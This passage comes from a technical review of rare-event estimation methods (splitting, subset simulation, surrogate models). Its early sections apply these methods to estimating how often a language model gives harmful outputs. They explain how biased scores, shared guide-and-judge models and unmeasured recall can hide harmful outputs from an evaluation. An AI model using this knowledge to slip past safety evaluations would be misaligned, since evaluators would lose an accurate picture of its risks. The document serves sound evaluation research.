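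A practical score can bring most of this benefit without estimating h accurately. Levels depend only on the order of the scores, so a score that is a thousand times too high everywhere works as well as a perfect one. Bins require even less, since they only need to separate answers with different prospects. Errors do damage when they put promising answers among hopeless ones. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues sorted answers into bins at random, and about nine runs in ten returned zero.

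Since the ideal score is unknown, analysts must approximate it. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a method from nuclear physics that improves the approximation over successive runs. Each run records what fraction of the paths through each region went on to the rare event, and those fractions become the score for the next run. The new score can still miss the same harmful outputs as the original. If no early run produces a harmful story, the estimated chance that a story will turn harmful is zero, and later runs will make even fewer copies of stories.

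A plausible score can also make splitting less precise than direct simulation. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give the example of customers who pass through one queue and then another, where the rare event is that the second queue becomes very long before both queues empty. The length of the second queue seems the obvious score. But if the first server is the slower one, the second queue usually overflows only after a long first queue has built up. The score rises when a customer moves from the first queue to the second, so the algorithm copies simulations in which the first queue has just become shorter. These copies tend to die out before the second queue overflows, and the variance can exceed that of direct simulation. When the first server is the faster one and the score is based on the number of steps still needed for an overflow, splitting can greatly reduce the variance. In one test, the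 variance per simulated path fell from 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

In *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) found that, in general, the levels must be consistent with the most likely path to the rare event, and that even then the method often falls short of the best possible efficiency. Their more favourable results, in the paper that quotes Kahn and Harris, apply to processes that can enter each level through only a limited number of states, whereas written answers can cross a level in a practically unlimited number of ways.

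### When the score defines the rare event

If the analyst counts every output above a final threshold as harmful, splitting estimates the probability that the score exceeds the threshold. Call such outputs flagged. There are two ways to write the probability that an output is both flagged and harmful:

P(flagged) × precision = P(harm) × recall

Dividing by recall gives

P(harm) = P(flagged) × precision / recall

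In the two-route example, suppose the threshold flags every case of open compliance, none of the stories, and one harmless answer in a million. Then P(flagged) is 2 × 10⁻⁶, precision is 50% and recall is 10%. The identity gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, the true probability. Without the correction, the estimate is a fifth of the true probability.

Wang and colleagues use this identity to correct the estimates of their SCARCE method, with precision and recall taken from labelled data. They require those data to come from the same distribution as the outputs whose failure rate they want to estimate. This matters for precision because it depends on how common harm is. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag one harmless output in 10,000. Its precision is 99.99% if half of the test set is harmful, 98.8% if one output in 100 is harmful, and only 0.8% if one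 in a million is. In the last case, the classifier flags about 100 harmless outputs per million and, on average, 0.8 harmful ones.

Precision is still easier to measure than recall. A splitting run produces many flagged outputs, and people can read a few hundred of them, taking account of their weights. Estimating recall is as hard as the problem splitting was meant to solve, because it requires a representative sample of harmful outputs, including those the score would not flag. In the example, only nine in a million outputs are harmful, so people would have to read about 11 million to find 100 harmful ones by direct sampling.

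Measuring recall on a collection of known attacks can make the corrected estimate too low. If most of these attacks produce open compliance, measured recall might be 90%. The corrected estimate would then be 10⁻⁶/0.9, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is about a ninth of the true value. Raising the threshold makes this worse because it usually increases precision but lowers recall, so the estimate depends more on recall, which is the hardest quantity to measure.

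When recall is unknown, the identity still gives a lower bound on P(harm) of P(flagged) × precision, because recall cannot exceed 1. In the example, the lower bound would be one failure in a million answers. To show that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound, which requires evidence about recall.

### When a judge labels the finished outputs

A judge that only labels finished outputs does not affect which outputs are sampled, so the weighted estimate is unbiased for the rate at which the judge flags outputs. The same identity connects that rate to the rate of harm. If the judge recognises both routes perfectly but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate converges to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the true value. The estimate is usable without correction only if the judge's false-alarm rate is well below the rate of harm.

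Errors in labelling are easier to repair than errors in the definition of the event, because the analyst can keep the finished outputs and their weights. Liu and colleagues prove that the same outputs still give an unbiased estimate if the definition of harm changes later, since the original model wrote all of them. A better judge, or a person, can relabel the outputs of an old run. If the score defined the event and the run kept only flagged outputs, relabelling can remove the false alarms but cannot recover the outputs the run discarded.

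Relabelling does not remove the sampling problem, because even a perfect judge will find no harmful stories in a run that happens to contain none. The new estimate is correct on average over many runs but can still show apparent bias.

### Why high levels fill with errors

A score's accuracy on ordinary outputs can say little about its accuracy at the highest levels. Splitting selects outputs because their scores are high, and a score can be high because the output is severe or because the score is wrong. Write

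score = true severity + error

and suppose that severity and error are independent. Which of them dominates at high scores depends on their tails, meaning how quickly large values become less likely.

Let severity follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that its density at v is proportional to e^(−v). Let the error be exponential with mean 2, so that large errors are more common than equally large severities. Among outputs with a total score of t, the density of severity is proportional to

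e^(−v) × e^(−(t − v)/2), which is proportional to e^(−v/2)

for v between 0 and t. For large t this is an exponential distribution with mean 2. At a score of 20, the average severity is therefore about 2 and the average error about 18. At a score of 40, the average severity is still about 2. Raising the level further selects only larger errors.

If the error instead has mean 1/2, its tail is lighter than severity's and the result reverses. By the same calculation, the average error is about 1 at any high score, so an output that scores 20 has an average severity of about 19. A noisy score can guide the search well if very large errors are rarer than very severe outputs.

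In the heavier-tailed case, the estimate can be close to the true probability of harm even when the score flags mostly harmless outputs. Suppose that harm means a severity above 10, which has a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and that the analyst defines the event as a score above 20, which has a probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. The two probabilities differ only by a factor of two, but fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are harmful, and the threshold flags only 1.3% of the harmful ones. The analyst could discover this by reading a few dozen flagged outputs, but not by comparing the two probabilities.

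If the error's tail is heavier still, for example a power law, the average severity at high scores falls back towards the ordinary average of 1, so the highest-scoring outputs are hardly more severe on average than outputs picked at random. This is sometimes called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. A related problem, overoptimisation, can occur when developers train a language model to get high reward from a learned reward model. Beyond some point, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse.

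Rescaling the score to lie between 0 and 1 does not help, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The assumption that error and severity are independent is a simplification, and only measurement can show how heavy the tail of a learned score's error is. Ordinary test sets contain few outputs as extreme as those at the top levels, so the most relevant evidence comes from reading the outputs that splitting produces.

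### Why the same model should not guide and label

When the score only guides the search and a separate judge labels the answers, selecting on the score's errors mainly wastes particles. The algorithm makes many copies of answers that the score overrates, but the judge marks them harmless, so they add nothing to the estimate. If the scoring model also labels the answers, it marks many of these as harmful, and the estimate includes them.

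If the same model guides the splitting and judges the outputs, the estimate still converges to the rate at which that model flags outputs, but the analyst loses the chance to notice an error. In the two-route example, with a separate judge that recognises harmful stories, about one run in 110 gives an estimate of 10⁻³, from which the analyst can see that the score has missed something. If the guiding classifier is also the judge, it labels those stories harmless, so every run gives about 10⁻⁶ and the estimate looks precise even though it leaves the harmful stories out.

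If the judge wrongly rejects some harmful stories, changing the guiding score does not expose the error, because the judge would still reject the stories that the new score found. Two models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so the judge should differ substantially from the guiding model. People should read a sample of the outputs on which the two disagree and a sample of those that both rate as harmful.

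| Job of the score | Effect of errors on the average estimate | Effect on a typical run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding, with shared weights and a separate final test | None | Too low if the score stays low on an important route to harm | Keep more particles at low scores, do many runs and compare different scores |
| Guiding, with low scorers stopped before they finish | Too low by the share of harm in the discarded answers | Too low by at least as much | Remove answers at random and increase the survivors' weights |
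| Defining the rare event | Wrong by the ratio of recall to precision | Same error, however many samples | Correct for precision and recall, or report only a lower bound if recall is unknown |
| Labelling finished outputs | Wrong by the ratio of the judge's recall to its precision | Same error, plus any apparent bias from guiding | Have people check labels, and relabel stored outputs with a better judge |
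| Guiding and labelling with one model | Same as for labelling | Shared blind spots leave little scatter to reveal the error | Use a judge with different training from the guide, and have people read a sample |

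## The record in engineering and finance

In structural engineering, credit risk and simulated driving, a simulator usually supplies both the score and the definition of failure, as the stress formula does for a steel beam. Anyone who accepts the simulator therefore has an exact test for failure, and only the sampling can introduce error. Engineers measure the margin before failure with a limit-state function, which is positive while the system is safe and zero or negative once it has failed.

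### Buildings and slopes

Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, tested their new method on two structures. One was a linear oscillator, in effect a weight on a spring, driven by a random force whose value at each moment is independent of its earlier values. The other was a five-storey building in an uncertain earthquake. The building's storeys yield under load, so their resistance depends on how far they have already bent. In both cases, failure was a first excursion, meaning that the response exceeds a limit at any time during the shaking. The natural score for such an event is the largest response during that time.

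Each sample is a complete earthquake. A 30-second record with 50 time steps a second takes 1,500 random numbers, which is too many for the ordinary Metropolis algorithm to work well. If it adds an independent standard normal change to each of 1,500 standard normal inputs, the probability density typically falls by a factor of about e⁷⁵⁰, so the algorithm rejects practically every change. It would accept much smaller changes, but then the new earthquake would be nearly the same as the old one.

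Au and Beck's version proposes a change to each number separately and accepts or rejects it using that number's density ratio. It then runs the simulator and checks whether the new earthquake still exceeds the level. With the same standard normal changes, about 70% of the numbers change at every step. *Subset sampling method*, a manual page for the reliability software OpenTURNS, recommends this sampler for problems with many inputs.

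Au and Beck (2003), in *Subset Simulation and its Application to Seismic Risk Based on Dynamic Analysis*, applied the method to linear and yielding structures under earthquake ground motions. They also used the samples to study which scenarios are likely when a structure fails. These scenarios can matter as much as the probability of failure, because rare failures may look different from common ones. *Modes of improbable slope failure in spatially variable cohesive soils* gives an example from soil mechanics. In ordinary simulations of a slope with randomly varying soil, the depth of a landslide is only weakly correlated with the slope's margin of safety. Subset simulation reached much rarer failures, which tended to be shallow. A shallow slide cuts through less soil than a deep one, so weak and strong patches are less likely to average out, and the soil is more likely to be weak nearly all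 the way along.

A problem with two inputs gives a better check on accuracy, because the exact answer is available. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and failure means that their product is above 12 or below −12. The exact probability of failure is 1.35 × 10⁻⁶. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, ran ordinary subset simulation on this problem 10,000 times at each of several sample sizes. With 4,000 samples per level, a run evaluated the limit-state function about 36,000 times and had a relative error of 49%. Direct sampling would need about 3.1 million evaluations for the same error, or 86 times as many.

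That is a large saving, but the error is still about five times what independent samples would give. The variance formula for fixed levels predicts an error of roughly 9% with 4,000 independent samples at every level. Most of the difference probably arises because successive states of the Markov chains are correlated.

The results also show that quantile levels bias the estimate upward. The average estimate was about 13% too high with 500 samples per level, 7% with 1,000, 4% with 2,000 and 2% with 4,000, so the bias roughly halved each time the number of samples doubled.

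### Many defaults in one year

Banks and investors want to know how likely it is that a large part of a loan portfolio defaults at once. Carmona, Fouque and Vestal (2009), in *Interacting particle systems for the computation of rare credit portfolio losses*, simulated a portfolio of 125 firms. This is the typical size of the pool behind a collateralised debt obligation, a security that bundles loans and divides the losses among investors in layers. Each firm's assets start at a value of 90 and fluctuate at random, and the firm defaults if they fall to 36. The fluctuations of any two firms have a correlation of 0.1. All the firms also share one volatility, which varies at random, so their assets all fluctuate more when it rises.

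Importance sampling is difficult here because no explicit formula for a good changed distribution is available. The standard changes also divide by the volatility, which makes the calculation unstable when the volatility is near zero. Splitting needs only a program that simulates the original model.

The algorithm simulates many copies of the 125-firm economy and pauses 20 times a year. The score is built from the lowest value that each firm has reached so far:

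V = log(lowest value of firm 1) + … + log(lowest value of firm 125)

At each pause the algorithm draws a new set of economies, choosing each one with a probability proportional to exp(−α × the change in V since the last pause). It uses no thresholds. Economies in which firms have just hit new lows tend to get more copies, and a larger α makes this tendency stronger. With α = 0.15, an economy in which all 125 firms have fallen 5% below their previous lows gets about 2.6 times as many copies as one with no new lows. At the end of the year the algorithm counts the defaults and divides out the accumulated weights, which makes the estimate unbiased.

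Direct sampling with 100,000 simulated years gave erratic estimates of the probability of more than 70 defaults in a year, and the estimates for 80 or more were usually zero. Carmona and colleagues obtained estimates in this range with 200 particles per run, though the pauses add some computation. The results hardly changed when they varied the number of pauses between 15 and 35, or when they replaced the logarithm with similar functions and the lowest value with the current one.

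Each value of α produced only a narrow range of default counts, with higher values producing more defaults. To cover the whole distribution, Carmona and colleagues ran the algorithm with many values of α and, for each number of defaults, kept the estimate from the most suitable one. They write that it is very difficult to estimate the entire distribution with one α without a bias. Their estimator is unbiased for every α, so they presumably saw apparent bias from a badly matched α.

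No exact answer exists for 125 firms, and direct sampling can't check the results beyond about 80 defaults. For a single firm with constant volatility, a formula gives the exact default probability, p. With 20,000 particles, the splitting estimates stayed close to the formula down to probabilities of about 10⁻¹⁴, but direct sampling with the same number of simulations failed below 10⁻⁴. The variance of the splitting estimate fell in proportion to p², so the relative error stayed about the same as default became rarer. In this test, splitting became the better choice once the default barrier was set below 65% of the firm's starting value. At 65%, the formula gives a default probability of about 7%.

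*Sequential Importance Sampling and Resampling for Dynamic Portfolio Credit Risk* proposes another method for estimating the probability of large credit losses. The method combines sampling from a changed distribution with resampling. Under technical conditions it is logarithmically efficient, meaning the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/p.

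The probability of 80 defaults is estimated from a model, and the sampling error can be tiny even when that model describes real firms badly. The probability depends heavily on the assumed correlation and on the behaviour of the shared volatility, and Carmona and colleagues leave aside how to fit those parameters to market data.

### A learned driving system with a physical score

The tested system can itself be a neural network, as long as the score comes from outside it. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways. Its vision system is a neural network, and a conventional planning program uses the network's output to plan the car's movements. They tested the whole system as a black box in the driving simulator CARLA.

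Each simulation put a car driven by OpenPilot and five other cars on about a kilometre of highway for up to ten seconds. The random inputs were the starting positions and speeds, the weather, and the behaviour of the other drivers, which came from a model fitted to recorded traffic. The score was the shortest time-to-collision during the simulation, meaning the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept moving as they were. Norden and colleagues counted any score below 0.1 seconds as a dangerous event, which includes crashes and very near misses.

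About one simulation in 10,000 was dangerous. At 20 metres a second, 10,000 simulations cover about 1,250 miles, so the estimated rate was one dangerous event per 1,250 miles. The reference value came from 160,000 direct simulations. At this rate they would contain only about 16 dangerous events, so the reference value has a relative error of 25%. Comparing against it can show little more than that splitting gave the right order of magnitude.

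Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten, compared with direct sampling that used the same number of simulations. With ten Metropolis steps per replacement, the idealised formula predicts an improvement of only about 12 times for an event this common. Direct sampling was more precise for events more common than about one in 1,000.

The paper's headline result, a roughly hundredfold reduction in simulations, came from a second stage. Norden and colleagues trained a generative model on the dangerous scenarios that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling. The model produced about 1,000 times as many very dangerous scenarios as direct sampling. If splitting had missed some kind of crash, the generative model would rarely have produced it, and the estimate could have looked more precise than it was.

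The failures fell into four groups, which combined direct sunlight or rain with a low or high relative speed between the cars. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly assigned a high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner didn't allow enough for that uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the other car. Neither part had failed completely, so testing them separately would not have found the problem.

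OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads by then. At the estimated rate of one dangerous event per 1,250 miles, it would have had about 8,000 such events, but Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. The estimate could still be right for the simulator, because the simulated conditions differed from those on real roads. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which the simulation lacked, and a human driver could take over. Six cars close together may also be a harder test than an average stretch of highway. Norden and colleagues say that their method is unbiased only for the simulated world, and that no search algorithm can correct unrealistic graphics or unrealistic drivers.

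### An exact score that leads the wrong way

In all of these studies the score and the definition of failure agree. Even then, subset simulation can move its samples to the wrong region, as Breitung (2017) showed in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* using small problems in which the limit-state function is exact.

In the first, u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard normal variables. A system has two parts, and it fails when either of two margins reaches zero:

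g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ if u₁ ≤ 3.5, and 4 − u₁ if u₁ > 3.5

g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ if u₂ ≤ 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ if u₂ > 2

The limit-state function g is the smaller of the two. The first part fails when u₁ exceeds 4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The second fails when u₂ exceeds 5, which is about 110 times less likely. Almost all failures therefore come from the first part. But g₁ falls slowly at first and quickly near the end, and g₂ does the opposite. The levels therefore favour the second part for most of the way:

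| Remaining margin | First part: condition and probability | Second part: condition and probability | Share of samples near the first part's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | u₁ > 3.7: 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | u₂ > 2: 2.3 × 10⁻² | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | u₁ > 3.8: 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | u₂ > 3: 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 5% |
| 0.1 | u₁ > 3.9: 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | u₂ > 4: 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
| 0 | u₁ > 4: 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | u₂ > 5: 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% |

Suppose that 100 of 500 samples survive each level. Around a margin of 0.3, an average of fewer than one of the 100 survivors is on the route to the first part's failure, so most runs lose that route there. Those runs then follow the second route to the end and produce an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low.

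The error comes from the shape of the function, not from the failure region. The simpler function min{4 − u₁, 5 − u₂} is zero at the same places, but it steers samples towards the first part from the start. At a margin of 2, for example, u₁ > 2 is about 17 times as likely as u₂ > 3. Breitung points out that many limit-state functions can describe the same failure region, and that the choice between them can change the result.

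Breitung mostly presents plots of where the samples went, which show that the method can fail but not how often. Kanjilal and Bect ran the first example 10,000 times. With 500 samples per level, the average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, very close to the 3.19 × 10⁻⁵ from 100 million direct samples. But most runs gave estimates that were far too low, and the typical error was a factor of 78 with 500 samples per level and still a factor of five with 4,000.

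On this problem, subset simulation had no real advantage over direct sampling. With 500 samples per level, it used about 4,500 function evaluations and had a relative error of 290%, while direct sampling with the same number of evaluations would have an error of 263%. With 4,000 samples per level, the errors are 92% for subset simulation and 103% for direct sampling.

Another of Breitung's examples changes the probabilities and leaves the score smooth. Failure means that 1.5x₁² + x₂² exceeds 52. The variable x₁ has a normal distribution, and so does x₂ up to 3.5, above which its tail is much heavier. Near the center, the easiest way to raise the score is to increase the size of x₁, because of the factor 1.5. Further out, the heavy tail makes failure through x₂ far more likely, with a probability of about two in a million, compared with less than one in 100 million for failure through x₁.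 In Breitung's plot, the samples moved along x₁. The early samples could not have revealed the heavy tail, because they contained almost no values of x₂ above 3.5.

A run can miss part of the failure region without underestimating the failure probability. Breitung also tested the product problem with a limit of 15 instead of 12, which gives four separate failure regions, one in each quarter of the plane. Of 50 runs, nine found all four regions, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. Breitung concluded that the method would underestimate the failure probability. Kanjilal and Bect's 10,000 runs with a limit of 12 contradict this, since their average estimates were slightly too high. The four regions are mirror images, so the conditional probability of reaching the next level is the same in each. A run whose samples all sit in one region therefore still gives a good estimate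 of the total probability, although it misses the other ways to fail.

Breitung also criticizes the error bars. In 500 runs on a similar problem, the estimates had a strongly skewed distribution, while their logarithms were close to normal. An interval of two standard deviations around the mean estimate is therefore misleading, and Breitung recommends computing it from the logarithms. That interval describes the spread of the runs better, but it is still misleading if nearly all of them missed the main route.

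### The same mistake in a queue

The difficulty in the two-queue example from L'Ecuyer and colleagues has the same cause as Breitung's first problem. The most likely way to reach an early level is not the way that leads to the rare event. Suppose one customer a minute arrives at the first queue, whose server can handle two a minute, and the second queue's server can handle three. The rare event is that the second queue reaches 40 before both queues are empty.

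In the most likely path, the first queue builds up to about 20 while the second stays short. The first server then works unusually fast, passing customers on faster than the second can serve them, so the first queue drains as the second grows to 40. These figures come from running the process backwards in time, which turns the problem into the ordinary emptying of a long queue.

The second queue stays nearly empty for the first half of this path, so a good score must also increase with the length of the first queue. An analyst who understands the system can see this from the service rates, but the definition of the rare event doesn't involve the first queue.

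### What the repairs fix

More samples help with Breitung's first problem, but slowly, because some samples on the first route have to survive the levels at which they're rare. An ordinary Markov chain takes steps too small to cross the gap between the two routes, but a chain that could jump freely between them could in principle solve the problem completely. About 0.5% of its samples, or two or three out of 500, would be on the first route at a margin of 0.3, as the table shows. Their share would rise to 5% at a margin of 0.2 and 60% at 0.1. Losing them early would do no lasting harm, since later jumps would replace them.

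Au and Beck's one-number-at-a-time sampler doesn't solve this, because its moves also have to land above the level. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) presents a method designed for cases where the shape of the input space or of the performance function keeps the chain from reaching every region. Kanjilal and Bect cite another approach, replica exchange, which runs chains at several levels and lets them swap positions. A sample can then drop to a low level, where the regions are connected, and climb back up into a different region.

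Kanjilal and Bect's own method divides the input space into sectors from the start, like slices of a cake centred on the origin, and sets a separate level in each. It compares samples only with others in the same sector, so it keeps samples in directions where the margin falls slowly. Once a sector reaches failure, the algorithm records its probability and concentrates on the rest. It stops when the unfinished sectors could add at most 0.1% to the total.

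They tested the method on Breitung's first problem with two sectors, divided in different ways:

| Method | Samples per level | Function evaluations | Relative error | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subset simulation | 500 | 4,527 | 290% | 78 |
| Ordinary subset simulation | 4,000 | 29,347 | 92% | 5.1 |
| One main failure route in each sector | 500 | 4,816 | 133% | 3.2 |
| One main failure route in each sector | 4,000 | 37,845 | 40% | 1.5 |
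| Left and right halves | 500 | 5,093 | 296% | 76 |
| Left and right halves | 4,000 | 39,787 | 96% | 5.6 |

A good division reduces the typical error from a factor of 78 to about three. Dividing the plane into left and right halves does not help, because the right half contains the first route and half of the second, which still compete there. So the method works if the analyst has some idea of where the failures are. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is one sector for every combination of positive and negative inputs. Twenty inputs would then need more than a million sectors, each with enough samples to set its own level. Kanjilal and Bect suggest that a later version could start with a single sector and split it when the samples form clusters, but this would not find a region that no samples had reached.

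Sectors also increase the relative error when they aren't needed. On the product problem with 4,000 samples per level, the error rose from 49% to 59% with four sectors and 73% with eight, but the runs found all four failure regions.

Multilevel splitting can also fail when the levels lead in the right direction but the chain's moves can't reach the failure region, as in a textbook example by Au and Wang that Breitung discusses. Au and Wang suggest looking for a sharp bend in the curve that plots each level against its estimated probability. Larger moves or more samples may then reach the failure region. Breitung's own examples need not produce such a bend, because the samples move steadily towards the wrong region.

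Breitung advises using subset simulation only when a separate method can confirm the result. For structures, that method could come from an older family that searches directly for the most probable failure points and approximates the failure region around them. The search has to start from several places, since there may be more than one such point. OpenTURNS's manual warns users about the counterexamples and advises them to use whatever they know about the physics of the system. Carmona and colleagues could check their method against a formula for one firm, and Norden and colleagues could run 160,000 direct simulations for an event with a probability of one in 10,000. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, a direct check with the same relative precision would take 16 billion simulations.

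## Learned scores in engineering and physics

Subset simulation still needs thousands of runs of the simulator. Bect, Li and Vazquez calculate in *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) that estimating a probability of one in a million with a 10% error takes about 30,000 runs. At ten minutes per run, that is nearly seven months of computing. Engineers therefore replace most of the runs with a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to a small number of simulator runs. Physicists often have a simulator fast enough to run many times but no good score, so they train a model to approximate the ideal score.

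### Surrogates for an expensive simulation

A surrogate can be a neural network, but many engineers prefer a Gaussian process because it also estimates its own error. This method assumes that the simulator's output varies smoothly with the inputs. At each input x it gives a predicted output μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is zero where the simulator has already run and grows with distance from those points. If failure means an output of zero or below, the surrogate's probability of failure at x is

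π(x) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A predicted output of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives π = 16%. That figure describes the engineer's ignorance about one fixed output, and a single true run at x would replace it with 0 or 1.

The procedure that needs the least computation is to run the surrogate on millions of inputs and count the failures it predicts. The surrogate then defines the rare event, so its mistakes bias the estimate. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) states that too few training runs, or badly placed ones, can make the estimated failure probability biased or unreliable. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) allows this bias to reduce the number of runs of the true model, and derives a bound on the bias.

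### Choosing where to run the true simulation

Bayesian subset simulation also relies on a surrogate for its final number, but it spends its true runs where they reduce the error most. In the version below, a higher output is closer to failure:

1. Run the simulator at a few well-spread inputs (five times as many as there are input variables) and fit a Gaussian process. Draw m particles from the original distribution.
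2. For any level, let g(x) be the surrogate's probability that the true output at x exceeds it. Choose the next level so that the ratio of the new g to the old g, averaged over the particles, is 0.1.
3. The chance that the surrogate puts x on the wrong side of the level is the smaller of g(x) and 1 − g(x). Find the input where one more true run should most reduce this chance, averaged over the original distribution. Run the simulator there, refit the surrogate and adjust the level.
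4. Repeat step 3 until the expected misclassified probability is less than half the estimated probability of exceeding the level.
5. Resample the particles in proportion to the ratio in step 2, move them with Metropolis steps that use only the surrogate, and return to step 2.
6. At the failure threshold, apply a stricter rule: the expected misclassified share must be below a tenth of the relative sampling error. Then multiply the averages from step 2.

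Bect and colleagues tested the algorithm on three standard problems with failure probabilities between 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ and 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. In one run on a system with two inputs and four ways to fail, it used 61 true evaluations: 10 at the start, 23 over eight intermediate levels and 28 at the final level. With 8,000 particles, it averaged 63 evaluations and had an error of about 10%. If each evaluation took one second, the whole calculation would take about three minutes, while ordinary subset simulation would take about 19 hours.

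Adding particles reduces the sampling error but not the surrogate's bias, so the rule for the last level requires more true runs as m grows. Over 100 repetitions of each problem, the bias was negligible compared with the scatter. However, the test problems were smooth functions with at most six input variables, and the stopping rule depends on the surrogate's estimate of its own uncertainty. A narrow failure region between the chosen inputs doesn't raise that estimate. Bect and colleagues recommend several passes with stricter tolerances, if the budget allows, to make sure that no failure mode has been missed.

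### Correcting the surrogate with true runs

Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, let the surrogate guide the sampling and use the true simulator to fix the final number. Let f(x) be the density of the inputs, and let pₛ be the average of π(x) over them, which is the surrogate's own estimate. The method draws inputs from the density

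h(x) = π(x) f(x) / pₛ

which favours inputs that the surrogate rates as likely failures. It then runs the true simulator on them. Write I(x) = 1 if the simulator shows a failure and 0 if not. Since f(x) = pₛ h(x)/π(x), the true probability is

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = pₛ × ∫ [I(x)/π(x)] h(x) dx

The last integral is a correction factor, which equals 1 for a perfect surrogate. The average of I(x)/π(x) over the sampled inputs estimates this factor. An input with π = 0.8 adds 1.25 to the sum if it actually fails and 0 if it doesn't.

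| Problem | Surrogate alone | Corrected | Reference | True runs, corrected method | True runs, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with 2 inputs | 5.03 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 × 10⁻³ | 4.78 × 10⁻³ | 112 | 522,000 |
| Formula with 50 inputs | 1.95 × 10⁻³ | 1.93 × 10⁻³ | 1.91 × 10⁻³ | 1,800 | 1,100,000 |
| Formula with 100 inputs | 1.83 × 10⁻³ | 1.70 × 10⁻³ | 1.73 × 10⁻³ | 2,700 | 1,450,000 |
| Buckling roof with 93 inputs | 2.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.32 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ | about 10,000 | 20,000 |

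The reference values for the formulas came from direct sampling. The reference for the roof, a curved shell with random variations in shape, stiffness, strength and thickness, came from subset simulation. The surrogate alone gave an estimate of the roof's failure probability 62% above the reference. The corrected estimate was within 4% of the reference, well inside the sampling errors of 12% to 14%. The correction factor was 0.641 with a standard error of about 0.08, so the surrogate's overestimate was probably not due to chance.

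The correction needs more true runs when the surrogate is poor, and in the roof example the method saved only about half of them. With two inputs, the correction did not change the estimate, which stayed 5% above the reference, a gap of about twice the combined sampling error.

The corrected estimate is right on average for any surrogate that assigns every failing input a nonzero probability of failure, but it can show apparent bias. Suppose pₛ is 10⁻⁴ and the surrogate has missed a failure region with a true probability of 10⁻⁵, where it sets π to 10⁻⁶. The chance that a sampled input lands in that region is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷. With 10,000 true runs per analysis, about one analysis in 1,000 would find the region and greatly overestimate the failure probability, while the rest would miss the region entirely.

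*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) reduces this risk by combining the surrogate's sampling distribution with the original one. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, no sample's weight can exceed ten. However, if the surrogate has missed a failure region, this mixture samples that region only a tenth as often as direct sampling would.

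Multifidelity methods, which combine a cheap model with an accurate one, can make the correction by addition:

true failure rate = surrogate's failure rate + average of (true label − surrogate's label)

Many fast surrogate runs estimate the surrogate's failure rate, and fewer true runs estimate the average difference between the true and surrogate results. The sum of the two estimates is correct on average however bad the surrogate is, but a bad surrogate makes the estimated difference noisy. The multifidelity version in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* provably has a lower variance than the ordinary estimator, as long as the surrogate's outputs aren't too negatively correlated with the true ones.

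### Learning the ideal score from recorded transitions

In physics, adaptive multilevel splitting gives unbiased estimates with almost any score, so a learned score can only change the variance. Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions*. They approximated the committor, the ideal score, from recordings of a system moving between two states. For each recorded moment, they found the 150 most similar moments and assumed that the system could next do whatever it had done after any of them. This turns the recordings into a finite Markov chain, for which standard methods give the probability of reaching the target state before the other. They scored each new state with a weighted average of the values at the ten nearest recorded states.

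One test used a landscape like the one in Bréhier and colleagues' experiment, with two channels between the valleys. After training on a recording with 21 transitions, the learned score gave a standard deviation 1.12 times the theoretical minimum, compared with 1.25 and 1.4 for two hand-made scores. Its variance was 20% and 36% lower than theirs, an improvement that was useful but modest because the hand-made scores were already decent. The learned score also removed the apparent bias. The hand-made score based on horizontal position again favoured the lower channel, and its average stayed below the result of direct simulation even over thousands of runs.

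The gain depended on how many transitions the training data contained. With two, the standard deviation averaged 1.6 times the minimum, which was higher than with either hand-made score. With eight or more, it was about 1.1 times the minimum and consistently lower than with either. A single transition was not enough because it can follow only one of the two routes. In a six-variable model of the atmosphere, the standard deviation fell to about 1.2 times the minimum with 38 transitions, but scores trained on very few could again be worse than a hand-made one.

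### When ordinary runs contain no successes

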